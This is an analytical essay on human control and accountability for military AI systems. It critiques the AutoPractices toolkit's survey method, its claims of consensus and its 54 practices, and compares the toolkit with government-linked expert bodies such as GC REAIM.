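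Critics could also object that a longer list of decision-makers leaves nobody responsible. When a conventional weapon fails, Conn and Bode write, the likely cause is an error by its user, an error at an earlier stage or physical damage, and an investigator can usually work out which. Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the drone footage, because the engineers used the data they had, the testers found 95 per cent accuracy, the ministry relied on the testers, and the commander relied on the ministry. Each of them can point to someone else, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, and a commander might even welcome the lifecycle view as an excuse. Criminal law offers little help, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an engineer who picked convenient footage two years earlier had no such intent.

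Looking only at the moment of use, however, tends to leave the operator in Elish's "moral crumple zone". Conn and Bode argue that if the operator was poorly trained, or the data arrived faster than she could follow, it may be unreasonable to hold her or even her commander accountable, and responsibility may have to fall on people at earlier stages. Blaming one person doesn't have to excuse another, just as a court can convict a driver of speeding and still hold the garage liable for faulty work on the brakes.

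The reply depends on being able to establish who did what. The IEEE framework handles this through a continuing activity in which people hand on responsibility and knowledge, with someone answerable at each stage. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) include the same idea in their definition of responsible AI, which requires that people's actions be traceable and accountable throughout a system's life. The British technology trade association techUK (2026) argues that accountability has to be part of the design, through clear decision rights, evidence auditors can check and control points that still work under stress.

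Records alone don't answer the objection. Conn and Bode say only that decision-makers at any stage "could and possibly should" be held accountable, and they accept that this may require new laws. Without such laws, a file naming forty people may mainly help them show that they followed procedure.

The reply is more convincing where a particular person can refuse to let the system move to the next stage. Conn and Bode recommend Human Readiness Levels, which rate from one to nine how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. The Pentagon adopted the scale in 2025. A low score gives a programme manager grounds to hold back a system that works well technically. Shanahan explains that the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires senior officials to review and decide on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again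 before fielding. An official who approves fielding can't easily claim that someone else made the decision. But officials reviewing the command-post software in a similar way would have seen the same test report, with the same 95 per cent, and would have caught the problem only if someone had asked about the footage.

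## The AutoPractices toolkit: how 49 experts produced it

Officials are more likely to ask where the footage came from if they have a list that includes the question. The AutoPractices team set out to write such a list. Between June 2024 and December 2025 they consulted 49 people about what designers, buyers, commanders and others should do at each of the nine IEEE stages, and in January 2026 they published 54 recommended practices. They also had a theory of why such a list might work even if governments never agree on detailed rules, and much of the evidence for that theory comes from air defence.

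### How habits turn into standards

AutoPractices grew out of AutoNorms, an earlier project that studied where norms come from. Bode led both projects, and the European Research Council funded both. Scholars had mostly looked for norms where governments argue about them. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) objected that this favoured deliberation over practice. A paper listed in the British International Studies Association's conference programme (BISA, 2021) went further and argued that norms can also emerge from things people do without discussing them.

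*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) applies this to human control. Autonomous technology is already part of many weapons and has shaped how states think about control. In public debate, however, people treat autonomous weapons as a future problem and discuss rules to adopt in advance.

Suppose a navy buys a gun system that leaves its crew six seconds to intervene. Instructors design a course around that limit, examiners pass the trainees who can work within it, and the navy asks for a system at least as fast in its next tender. Nobody has decided that six seconds is enough for human control, but an officer who asks for a minute now has to justify it.

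The six seconds are realistic. At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems, and Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 types in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Several short-range ones, including the Crotale and the Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

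Bode and Watts also reconstruct what an Iranian crew faced in January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier, and commanders had warned the air defence network several times that cruise missiles were coming. The crew's Tor-M1 launcher was working on its own, and the crew did not have a full picture of the air traffic. They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and according to the Iranian account they tried to reach their superiors but could not get through. They should have recognised the plane as an airliner from its speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor.

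The crew clearly had little control, but how much automation contributed to this is less clear. People who expect an attack and cannot reach their headquarters might make the same mistake with a fully manual weapon. Bode and Watts themselves write that the level of human control over the launcher in the Malaysia Airlines 17 case remains uncertain.

Bode and Watts acknowledge a further limit of their catalogue. They built it from manufacturers' marketing, ministry factsheets, think-tank reports and news stories, so it mostly records what systems can do rather than how crews use them, which matters a good deal for a theory about practice. Armed forces rarely publish the rules under which crews operate, and a crew may never switch on the automatic mode. Bode and Watts therefore call their entries indicative rather than definite.

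Their better evidence is how militaries reacted. Specialists in human-machine interaction recognised that crews had been left with a minimal but impossibly complex role, and some forces changed their tactics, but none of this led to a fundamental rethink about adding more automation. Militaries might well react this way if they had come to see the reduced role as normal, but they might also do so if they disliked it and knew no other way to stop a fast missile. The difference matters because a change of habits could alter a norm but would do little about the speed of missiles. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, since nobody states such a norm openly.

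Loitering munitions make a better test, because an army that attacks with one is usually not racing against an incoming missile. If armies accept weak supervision here too, the speed of missiles cannot be the only reason for it. Bode and Watts (2023) extended their research to these weapons in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which, according to the Center for War Studies, examined whether developing, testing and fielding them since the 1980s had affected social norms of human control. In a blog post for the ICRC, Bode and Watts (2023) argued that the munitions set problematic precedents, and listed Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the conflicts in which forces had used them. But it is no easier to find out what the operators did, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed.

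### The bottom-up argument

AutoPractices based its remedy on this diagnosis. The grant summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, says that "practices make norms". If careless habits can lower the standard of human control, better habits might raise it, and the people who design, buy and operate the systems could start without waiting for a treaty. The team calls this governing from the bottom up and doesn't offer it as a substitute for law. The project describes its approach as complementary to what states are doing, and Bode and Watts called for binding international rules in both 2021 and 2023.

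The theory gives a reason to think that new practices would shift the norm if militaries adopted them, but its weak point is that it doesn't explain why they would. According to Bode, the old norm grew because missiles got faster and militaries wanted weapons that could keep up. A list of recommendations changes neither of these pressures. The team accepts that any change will be gradual and will depend on whether existing policies leave people enough room to work differently.

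The air defence research also doesn't settle which practices to change, because the same cases have supported two different emphases. In 2021, Bode and Watts considered human-machine interaction at the moment of use to be the decisive element of control, more than anything people do earlier, such as during research and development. AutoPractices puts much more weight on the early stages. Bode's reason, given in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, is that the choices that determine control are often made at the design stage, and there are limits to what anyone can change later. Both views can be true, since a designer decides what the operator will be able to do in the ten seconds she has.

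### From survey to toolkit

The AutoPractices Project and Nadibaidze describe the process in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. Between June and September 2024, the team reviewed the literature, wrote its definition of human agency and adopted the IEEE lifecycle.
2. They chose participants for their knowledge of AI, especially in defence. They wanted political and ethical, technical, legal, military and civil society experts, and people from every continent except Antarctica.
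3. From October 2024 to March 2025, they shared an online survey with eight open questions, all of them optional. Several asked for a "top 3", for example of activities that strengthen human agency or damage it.
4. Team members also interviewed participants one by one. The interviews were semi-structured, which here meant that the interviewer adapted the questions to each person's expertise, so two people might cover quite different ground.
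5. In April 2025, the team sorted the answers into eight themes. These became the draft of the Map of Practices.
6. Participants discussed the draft map at an online workshop on 26 May and another in Odense on 17 June, where they also worked through a scenario about a swarm of underwater vehicles. The grant summary had foreseen three workshops, but the team held two.
7. The team launched the finished map on 4 September 2025, according to SIPRI, whose researcher Alexander Blanchard was a member.
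8. The team then wrote a draft of the toolkit, going back to the original answers as well as the map. They sent it to the 21 people who had attended the workshops, revised it after their comments, and published it in January 2026.

The survey fits Bode's theory less well than one might expect, because the theory is about what people do every day, often without thinking about it, and the survey asked which activities people considered important. A respondent could answer well without ever having done any of them. To study everyday practice, a researcher might sit in a control room or ask a procurement officer to describe the last contract she signed.

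The team left the words "practices" and "systems" undefined so that participants could answer from their own experience. Some participants wrote about autonomous weapons, some wrote about decision-support software, and some did not specify. This suited the team's aim of gathering ideas from several fields. But a recommendation made with missile defence in mind may be wrong for software that produces target lists, and readers of the toolkit usually can't tell which system a participant was thinking of.

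### How thematic coding works

The team used thematic coding to draw eight themes from the free-text answers. In this method, a researcher attaches a short label to each relevant passage, then groups similar labels under broader headings. The team did the later rounds of coding in NVivo, a program for labelling and sorting text.

For example, one respondent, whom Nadibaidze identifies only as S#23, wanted to allow a rapid process when a situation is "absolutely time critical", such as when something fast is heading towards the defenders. Another, S#33, recommended "tactical patience", meaning a slower tempo. A coder could label both passages "restrictions on speed", since both concern how quickly people have to decide. That label then falls under the theme that humans must be able to intervene, along with others such as the ability to override a system or check its output against another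 source.

The Map of Practices still includes S#23's remark as an exception to the limits on speed. The toolkit keeps the limits, and even the phrase about patience, but omits the exception, which was the only condition given for when a commander should not follow the advice. All that remains of it is general advice to fit measures to the context. Someone who reads only the toolkit will not learn that a participant had raised much the same problem as Singapore's delegate in Geneva.

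The coders' expectations can also affect what they find. The team started with nine themes that it expected from the literature, and says that these did not dictate the analysis. Four of them (accountability, testing, training, and keeping AI from replacing people) came through almost unchanged. But the answers led the team to merge others into larger themes and to add new ones, such as feedback between users and developers.

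The survey questions also influenced the themes. Accountability, testing, training and risk assessment are four of the eight final themes and the subjects of the last four questions. When people are asked to name up to three essential training measures, many will name some, so training will turn up as a theme. The experts' interest in feedback between users and developers is more informative, because no question was directly about it. Nadibaidze does not report whether two people coded the same answers independently, which is a common way to check that the themes do not depend on one reader's judgment.

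### Who the 49 were

The toolkit acknowledges 37 of the 49 participants by name; the other 12 did not give explicit consent to be named. It does not list anyone's employer, and all 49 took part in a personal capacity, so no ministry, company or army has endorsed the result. This arrangement lets a serving officer criticise how her ministry buys software without appearing to speak for it.

The toolkit ends with a list of the named participants' publications, which is the best clue to what they do. Of the 37, 28 appear on it, mostly with work on the law, ethics or politics of military AI. Shanahan, the retired general, and the philosopher Wood are both on the list. Many of the texts were published by universities or academic journals, and others by UNIDIR, the ICRC, the Alan Turing Institute in London, or the peace research institutes in Stockholm and Oslo, though people don't always work for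 the institutions that publish them. The nine without a listed publication may include more practitioners. So may the 12 anonymous participants, because officers, officials and company engineers often have more reason than academics to stay anonymous.

Some participants already knew the team. By the time the toolkit came out, Ishmael Bhila had written with Bode, Netta Goussac with Blanchard, and Zena Assaad with Ariel Conn. This is unsurprising in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but people who publish together tend to see a problem in similar ways, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among strangers. The footnotes need similar care because the team chose to cite participants' own publications where they were relevant to a practice. A reference beside a recommendation is therefore often to work by someone who helped produce that recommendation, or by a member of the team.

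The team also decided not to publish how many participants came from each profession because, Nadibaidze explains, its categories might not match how participants would describe themselves. A lawyer who spent ten years in the military, for example, could reasonably object to being listed under either profession. But the survey could have asked participants to choose one or more labels themselves. Privacy might have been a better reason, because in a group of 49, a table showing one military expert from South America would nearly identify that person.

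The missing figures affect at least one of the team's conclusions. Most of the participants' responses concerned the early stages of a system's life, which the team takes as a sign of how important those stages are. That may be right, but if only five of the 49 had ever operated such a system, the emphasis could simply reflect who answered, because engineers, lawyers and academics mostly know about design, testing and rules rather than use. Neither publication reports how many people the team invited or how many declined, and people who think machines should take over more targeting decisions had little reason to fill in a survey about strengthening human agency.

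This matters once the team starts to describe what experts as a group believe. It would matter little if the aim were only to collect ideas, because that requires a wide range of people rather than a representative sample, and 49 experts from several fields can think of most things a ministry ought to consider.

### What the team means by consensus

The AutoPractices toolkit states in an appendix that shared conclusions across the participants "indicate a consensus" for shaping a positive norm around these practices. But neither the toolkit nor the map reports how many people supported any particular practice, so readers can't distinguish a practice that 40 people suggested from one that a single person mentioned in an interview.

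Most quotations in the map carry a code for the person quoted, such as S#27. These quotations come from 12 survey respondents and one interviewee, some of whom are quoted three or four times. The toolkit leaves the codes out, so its readers cannot tell whether two quotations are from the same person.

Nadibaidze explains that the analysis was a qualitative search for common themes and patterns, which is a normal way to treat open answers. The team could also have used the survey's "top 3" questions to report counts, for example of how many respondents named independent testing among their most important activities. Such counts would have been only a rough guide, because a respondent who leaves testing out may still favour it.

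The two publications record some disagreement, mostly about words. Besides the complaint about the definition of agency, some participants pointed out that the English distinction between responsibility and accountability does not translate neatly into French, German or Mandarin. No practice has a note saying that some participants opposed it, although the authors say they did not resolve participants' differences in experience and perspective. They call the toolkit "intentionally diverse" and argue that no single solution would suit every military.

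Participants also had unequal chances to object. The executive summary says that stakeholders reviewed both the map and the draft toolkit, but according to the appendix on method, the draft went only to the 21 who had attended a workshop. The other 28 count towards the headline figure of 49, but the appendix does not mention them seeing the final recommendations before publication. The acknowledgements do caution that the toolkit may not reflect every participant's views. In Geneva any delegation could have blocked the text, but AutoPractices participants had no veto or vote, and the team decided what to do with their comments.

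The project had assumed part of this consensus from the start. According to the grant summary, it aimed to build a positive norm of human control, and the survey questions were about how people should exercise human agency, not whether more of it is always better. The authors state this assumption openly, but people who accepted an invitation to such a project could be expected to agree with its purpose.

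### Other ways to consult experts

If the participants had negotiated the text on behalf of their employers, the toolkit would have shown what armies and companies were willing to accept. People read a draft more critically when they may have to follow it, as Singapore's delegate did over air defence. AutoPractices participants could ignore any recommendation they disliked, and adding another obliged nobody to do anything, which may partly explain why there are 54. But negotiators would probably have removed much of the detail, as they did in Geneva, and a ministry would have gained little from another short list of principles.

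Calibrated expert judgement could have shown whether the experts know what works. In this method, the organiser asks experts for numerical estimates and includes some test questions whose answers he already knows, such as what share of planted errors operators caught in a past experiment. For each question, experts give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true figure about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only eight times is overconfident, and the organiser gives her other estimates less weight.

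The organiser can then ask about effects nobody has measured, such as how many more errors an operator would catch with sixty seconds per target instead of ten. The answer would be an estimate with a realistic range of uncertainty, which would help a ministry separate the practices experts like from those they expect to make a difference. But the organiser needs enough real experiments to supply the test questions. The method also cannot determine how much risk to civilians is acceptable, because that is not a question of fact.

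The Delphi method would have been the easiest to add. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without holding a meeting. Participants separately rate a list of statements. The organiser then shows everyone the group's ratings and the reasons given, without names. Participants rate the statements again, changing their ratings if they wish, and the organiser can repeat this until the ratings settle.

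Suppose the 49 participants had rated limits on the speed of decisions from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential), with 40 giving an 8 and nine giving a 2. The average would be close to 7, which looks like broad support. But the reasons participants gave might show that all nine low raters were thinking of incoming missiles. The organiser could then split the statement in two, one for missile defence and one for target lists, and find near-agreement on both. The results would have kept S#23's exception and included a figure for it. Anonymity would also have helped a junior researcher who did not want to contradict a senior officer at a workshop.

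Delphi has its own faults. People who see the group's average may drift towards it without being persuaded, and high ratings from 40 participants would still only be opinions about whether a practice works. But it would have taken little work. At half a minute per practice, a participant could have rated all 54 in less than half an hour, and the team already had a draft it could have sent to all 49 experts. Neither AutoPractices publication mentions Delphi or explains why the team did not ask for ratings.

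## The AutoPractices toolkit: what its 54 practices say

The toolkit groups its practices by stage of the IEEE lifecycle, so a procurement officer can quickly find the three written for procurement. Operational command and tactical use share one list because their practices overlap, and five more practices apply at every stage. Each entry has a one-sentence heading, some explanation, and a note of which parts of human agency it serves: understanding the system, deliberating in time, or acting in a way that affects its use. Many of the practices are old, and the AutoPractices Project team points out that defence organisations already follow them for other equipment. The team wants them to do the same for equipment that contains AI.

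Counting the notes for each stage gives these totals:

| Stage | Practices | Understand | Deliberate | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Research and development | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Procurement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Testing (TEVV) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Education and training | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Political and strategic | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and tactical use | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
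| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-cutting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 42 | 41 | 27 |

Most of the 54 practices serve more than one purpose, and 18 serve all three: understanding, deliberation and the capacity to act. More than three-quarters serve understanding and about as many serve deliberation, but only half serve the capacity to act. Thirteen serve only understanding, three serve only deliberation, and none serves only the capacity to act.

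Part of this gap comes from how the team marked the practices. The team marked none of the seven training practices for action, although one covers teaching operators to use the mechanisms for intervening. It did mark the cross-cutting practice on training for action, reasoning that operators who know those mechanisms can act. The toolkit gives no rule for assigning the marks, and someone else could reasonably have marked several more practices for action.

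I think some of the gap is real, though. Four of the 27 practices that serve action repeat nearly the same sentence about implementing the risk framework and the mechanisms for human intervention, each at a different stage. Giving people knowledge is also easier than giving them power. A ministry can add a lesson to a course without changing who makes decisions, but an operator can stop a strike only if her commander accepts that she may delay his operation.

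The operator who rejected a peaceful gathering as a target did not stop another unit from going ahead with the same recommendation. None of the 54 practices requires that everyone who received a recommendation be told when an operator rejects it. The nearest are a suggestion that several operators review targeting decisions and advice to consider how an error travels down the chain of command. Bode (2026) came closer in Geneva, where she recommended channels for passing concerns and risks across the chain of command.

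### Limits to set before anyone builds the system

Political and military leaders should first decide what the system is for, and where, when and against what kinds of target people may use it. They should also identify tasks for which AI is unsuitable, and record all this in documents that armed forces already write, such as a concept of operations, which describes how a force intends to use a piece of equipment. Engineers then know what to build, and testers know which conditions to reproduce.

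For the command-post software, the limits might be one region, daylight only, and no use against individuals. Engineers could build these limits into the interface, so that no recommendation appears outside the region or after dark. One survey respondent, whom Nadibaidze quotes in the map, said this is possible only if someone has thought of the restrictions beforehand. Khachatryan, who derives requirements for military AI from humanitarian law, wants "hard-wired limits on where and when systems may operate".

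The AutoPractices version is softer. At the stage of use, commanders should keep a system within the anticipated circumstances "to the extent possible". This is realistic, because wars rarely go as planned, but it gives a commander in a hurry an excuse to go beyond those circumstances, and the toolkit doesn't name anyone who would have to approve it.

Leaders also decide before development how much risk they will accept, and match the level of human intervention to it. The higher the risk, the more people should be able to check, slow down or stop the system. The toolkit has no risk scale of its own but refers readers to one by Shanahan (2024), in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, which has five levels:

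1. Weapons that most states think nobody should use, or perhaps even develop. The standard example is AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Lethal weapons that keep learning after deployment, with no possibility of human intervention, might also belong here.
2. High-risk weapons, which are permitted but need the strictest safeguards.
3. Medium-risk weapons, which would normally include purely defensive autonomous systems.
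4. Critical decision-support systems, such as a generative model that plans attacks.
5. Non-critical decision-support systems, for example in personnel or finance.

Shanahan, who built on a model by the retired Indian general R.S. Panwar, would also consider whether a weapon is lethal, whether it is part of a swarm and whether its effects are reversible.

A ministry could attach a rule to each level, such as requiring a second operator for everything at level 2. But the command-post software would fall into level 4, where Shanahan thinks the tolerance for risk "might be higher than for kinetic weapon systems". A ministry that set safeguards by level alone could give the software's operator fewer of them than a missile crew, even though a strike on a wrong target she approves is just as deadly as one by an autonomous weapon. The AutoPractices team partly guards against this with a separate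 practice, in which leaders also classify the system's role in the use of force and consider how it might unintentionally influence people's decisions.

### Giving people something to judge, and practice in judging it

The practices on interfaces are among the most concrete. Designers should offer several courses of action and avoid nudging people towards one of them, for example by making the "approve" button larger and greener than the "reject" button. A targeting interface can also display the data points that led the software to pick a target. If a building is labelled "command post", the operator might see that the label is based on eleven people arriving on foot and one image from the previous evening, with no radio signals. She might also see a second possible reading, "public gathering".

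More evidence takes longer to read, so in ten seconds the better screen might only confuse her. The team recognises this and recommends giving users enough information without overloading them. It suggests involving users in the design and then testing the interface with them, which is probably the only way to find the right amount. It also suggests that designers model users' stress and fatigue, because one person may have to work with several systems at once.

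Testers should examine how well people understand the system as well as whether it works. They should be independent and treat a vendor's claims, and even an ally's test results, as only part of the evidence. Lawyers, ethicists and operators should take part, and testing may lead to a decision not to deploy the system. Jessica Dorsey and Zena Assaad, two participants in the project, argue in Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* that vendors' claims need this scrutiny because Silicon Valley's habits seem to have spread to military acquisition, where speed and scale now take priority over legal compliance and reducing risk.

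Training in cross-checking teaches operators to compare each recommendation with another source. This is meant to help them catch errors and keep up their own skill at assessing targets. Bode describes it as a safeguard against deskilling. The other source has to be independent, because if the software and the analyst's report both rely on the same drone footage, their agreement does little to confirm the recommendation. The entry on this practice cites no experiment showing how much such training helps.

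### Slowing down, stopping and looking back

During an operation, people should be able to slow a system down, override it by hand or switch it off, and a unit can have more than one operator review each targeting decision. Each of these measures has a drawback. An operator who spends ten seconds on each recommendation can review 360 an hour, but only 60 if she spends a minute on each. Her commander must then accept a sixth as many decisions or find six times as many operators. Switching the system off is useful only if the unit can still work without it. Nadibaidze's map also included recalling a weapon after launch, which the toolkit omits.

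A second operator will tend to miss the same wrong targets as the first, because both see the same persuasive screen and the second may also know that the first has approved. If each misses 20 per cent of the wrong targets and their errors are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. But in the worst case the second operator misses everything the first did, and 20 per cent still get through.

Under two of the practices, units should log the targeting process and collect data on malfunctions and accidents, much as flight recorders do in civil aviation. The team adds that the record should cover how the people involved saw events and how the system reached its output, which requires explainable AI. A bare log shows only that the operator authorised a strike. If it also recorded what was on her screen and how long she looked at it, a reviewer might find that she approved 358 of the 360 recommendations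 she saw in an hour and never opened the evidence.

Khachatryan wants such records to be tamper-resistant and to cover every input and decision. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who took part in the survey, warned against turning record-keeping into extensive surveillance. She has a point, since an operator who expects her superiors to use the log against her has less reason to report her doubts. The team notes that documentation does not reduce risk unless the organisation welcomes honest feedback. Both practices on records count only towards understanding.

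After the military uses a system, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts should compare what happened with the original risk assessment, and document whether the military can keep using it or should pause, update or retire it. Somebody should also review the data from the operation before engineers use it for an update, so that they don't retrain the software on the operator's mistakes. The panel still has to find out which approvals were mistakes, which may be very hard once a building has been destroyed. Any update should lead to more testing.

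### Four choices about an underwater swarm

Participants in the two workshops tried out some of these ideas on a scenario that Conn and Bode had prepared for the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. In the scenario, military leaders propose new software for a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. The software will track and classify objects and help operators decide whether to attack. This is close to current practice. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Simulation & AI Train UUV Swarms for Autonomous Undersea Warfare* (2025) reports that the contractor SAIC deployed a swarm of four such vehicles to patrol an area with sonar during a 2025 exercise by the United States, Australia and their allies. The toolkit includes the scenario without model answers, but some of the options fit its practices better than others.

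The first choice, made before development, is whether the vehicles select which data to send or send everything and make the operator wait for it. The two practices that apply are classifying the system's role in the use of force and settling the trade-offs in how it presents information. If the vehicles select the data, the operator gets it in time to deliberate but understands less, because she can't know what they left out.

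If the vehicles send everything, the operator could in principle understand the situation fully, but only after a delay. Suppose that each of four vehicles takes one sonar image a minute and the link needs 40 seconds to transmit an image. After ten minutes, she would be looking at images more than six minutes old. She might understand where a submarine had been, but too late to decide or act in time. The scenario doesn't include a compromise, but a sensible one would be for people to set the rules for what the vehicles send, and for the operator to be able to request the rest.

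The researchers then choose between two systems of documentation. The first records every design choice and test result and requires key people to sign off before the project moves on, which slows development considerably. The second lets team leaders decide how much to write down, with periodic reviews. The practices on documenting limitations in the data and tracing decisions clearly favour the first system. It helps later users understand what was built, and it lets the people who sign off hold the project back by refusing. The second system saves time, but it will leave gaps wherever a team leader saw no problem, which is where later users most need a warning. The AutoPractices team also recommends stricter records of use for high-risk systems. The researchers could likewise keep full records for target classification and lighter ones for, say, battery management.

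At the testing stage, the two options differ in what the operator can do when a vehicle meets an object that it can't identify but she recognises as harmless. Under the first, she can immediately teach the swarm to ignore such objects in future. Under the second, she can log that particular object, but any change to the swarm's logic has to wait for another round of testing.

This is the only one of the four choices that is mainly about acting, and the first option gives her far more power to act. It also changes the swarm's error rates during the operation, so the test results no longer describe the system she is using. If she teaches it to ignore lobster pots and an enemy hides a sensor in one, no vehicle will flag it for her. The practices on retesting after updates and on extra safeguards for systems that learn during use support the second option. Under that option, however, the swarm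 will flag every new lobster pot, and after the fortieth she may stop looking carefully, which harms deliberation. Perhaps she could be allowed to turn off these alerts for a day in one bay while testers examine a permanent change.

The last choice is between three interfaces. The first shows only a summary, which is quick to read, but the operator can't see what it is based on, so she understands less and has little to deliberate about. The second has a fixed layout, with a summary on top and all the data underneath. The third is dynamic and shows more or less detail depending on the system's estimate of what she needs. This may save her from overload, but the software again controls what information she sees.

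The toolkit supports both the second and the third. One practice recommends interfaces that adapt to how much a person can handle. Another, on training, says people can predict an interface more easily if it does not constantly change. The team doesn't discuss how these fit together. They are compatible if the software adapts only the pace or the number of alerts and keeps all information accessible and in the same place. The dynamic interface in the scenario changes more than that, so the fixed one with full access seems the better choice.

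All four choices are made before the swarm goes to sea, and none of them determines what happens if the operator rejects a target. If a workshop had added this question, participants would have had to discuss who can stop an attack and how quickly.

### The four take-aways and the limits the authors state

The team condenses the practices into four take-aways for policymakers, developers and users:

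- Establish boundaries early in the lifecycle. Decisions made then determine how many meaningful choices people have later, and even senior leaders may have less agency than they think.
- Implement feedback and communication across the lifecycle, especially between users and developers.
- Prioritise education and training for everyone involved, including policymakers, and cover the whole network of systems rather than one machine.
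- Adopt concrete strategies for carrying out the practices. An organisation should first take stock of its resources and expertise, then compare its current practices with the toolkit and choose priorities, and then exchange experience with others.

The fourth amounts to advice to use the other three. None of them is mainly about the power to slow or stop a system, although the team argues that early boundaries also create opportunities to act.

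The authors are fairly open about what the toolkit can't do. They separate its practices from legal obligations and tell organisations choosing priorities that the obligations are "a must". A ministry can't, for example, postpone the legal review of a new weapon as if it were just one of the 54 practices.

The practices also assume good faith, but a programme manager who sincerely believes in human control may still have strong reasons to cut corners, such as a June deadline. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that existing oversight formally keeps a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine it. The practices on independent testing would help, but only if the manager can't overrule the testers.

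Money and staff also limit how fully organisations can follow the practices. For example, the team recommends keeping several suppliers so that no single company can dictate terms, but adds that this depends on resources and infrastructure. A small country that buys one finished product from abroad may have no say in its design and nobody qualified to test it. The team acknowledges such differences and recommends that organisations plan for them, but leaves capacity building outside the toolkit's scope.

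The practices reflect the AI that participants knew. AI agents, which act without direct human guidance, have improved a great deal since the survey closed in March 2025, and the authors expect to have to adapt some of the practices for these agents. They also say the cybersecurity practice needs more detail than they could give.

### Could anyone audit this?

Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that most policy proposals on AI in warfare rely on vague calls for human control. She warns that these proposals may remain aspirational unless they specify why and how humans should be involved and what the policy governs (PRIO, 2025). Bode and colleagues similarly wrote that principles now had to be "spelled out in practical terms". The toolkit does this more than a list of principles would, but six of its 54 headings use "appropriate" or "appropriately",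 a standard an auditor cannot measure.

Take the practice on independent testing, which begins "Continuously test with independent audits". Suppose that the ministry with the command-post software shows an auditor one report a year by a consultancy that the supplier pays. The auditor may suspect that this is neither continuous nor independent, but the text doesn't say how often to test or whom the testers must be independent of. A checkable version for this software could read as follows:

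- A team that reports to neither the supplier nor the office buying the system tests it before fielding, every six months afterwards, and after any change to the model or the screen.
- Twenty trained operators, at the end of a normal shift and at the planned pace, each judge 15 peaceful gatherings that the software has wrongly flagged, mixed in with real command posts. The footage comes from the region where the unit will serve.
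- The system passes if the operators approve no more than three of these 300 gatherings.
- If it fails, nobody may use it until it passes. Only a named official may grant an exception, in writing and for no more than 30 days.

An auditor could check every line. The number of gatherings tested also matters. If the operators wrongly approve three of 300 gatherings, and the cases are independent, the ministry can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3 per cent. If it had tested only 30 and the operators had wrongly approved none, the true error rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

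The AutoPractices team doesn't write its practices this way because it thinks no single solution suits every military, and it leaves many details to local conditions and available resources. My figures, for example, would be useless for a crew facing incoming missiles, and some armies do not have twenty operators to spare. A fixed test can also become an end in itself. The team warns against checklists that people follow merely to get a project delivered, and a supplier who knew which 300 gatherings the test used could tune the software to them.

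This explains why the toolkit contains no universal numbers, but not why it so rarely tells a ministry to choose its own. It could have left the figures blank and still recommended that each organisation write down who tests, how often, what counts as failure and what happens after a failure. Participants had offered material for such recommendations, and one proposed contracts that would let users demand changes at no additional cost if the system drifted from the conditions it was designed for and human control suffered. The map also states that a military should not acquire a system unless design and testing have shown it to be understandable and predictable. Neither provision appears in the toolkit in that form.

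The objection applies less to some practices, which are already close to checkable. An auditor can find out whether a unit logs its targeting process, whether users helped design the interface and whether anyone retested the system after an update. "Appropriate calibration of trust" would be much harder to check, and a ministry that adopts the toolkit would benefit from rewriting such entries first.

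## Guidance from bodies close to governments: the Global Commission and UNIDIR

No ministry endorsed the AutoPractices toolkit, and none has to respond to it. Two other groups of experts have worked much closer to officials. The Dutch foreign ministry set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which published its recommendations in September 2025. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, funded by voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. Both cover many of the same topics as AutoPractices and involve some of the same people, so comparing the three gives some idea of what difference government sponsorship makes.

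### A commission with a foreign ministry behind it

The Dutch government announced the Commission at the first REAIM summit in February 2023. Four months later, the foreign and defence ministers explained the plan in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). Prominent people from politics, business, universities and civil society would write strategic advice on rules for military AI, supported by a group of academic experts. The Netherlands would decide the Commission's membership and mandate in consultation with South Korea, which was to host the next summit.

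The ministry then invited people. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024) describes the members as having the "expertise and legitimacy" to speak on the Commission's subjects. According to Utrecht University's *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM*, Dorsey joined the expert advisory group for her knowledge of humanitarian law and AI. These reasons explain why the people invited were suitable, but not why the ministry preferred them to other suitable people.

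The Commission had a chair (Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister), 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. The commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, who have both campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. The advisers included Bode, Conn, Dorsey and Assaad, who all took part in AutoPractices, and Yasmin Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR. Because the Commission shared members with AutoPractices and UNIDIR, agreement among the three, for example that human control depends on a system's whole lifecycle, is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

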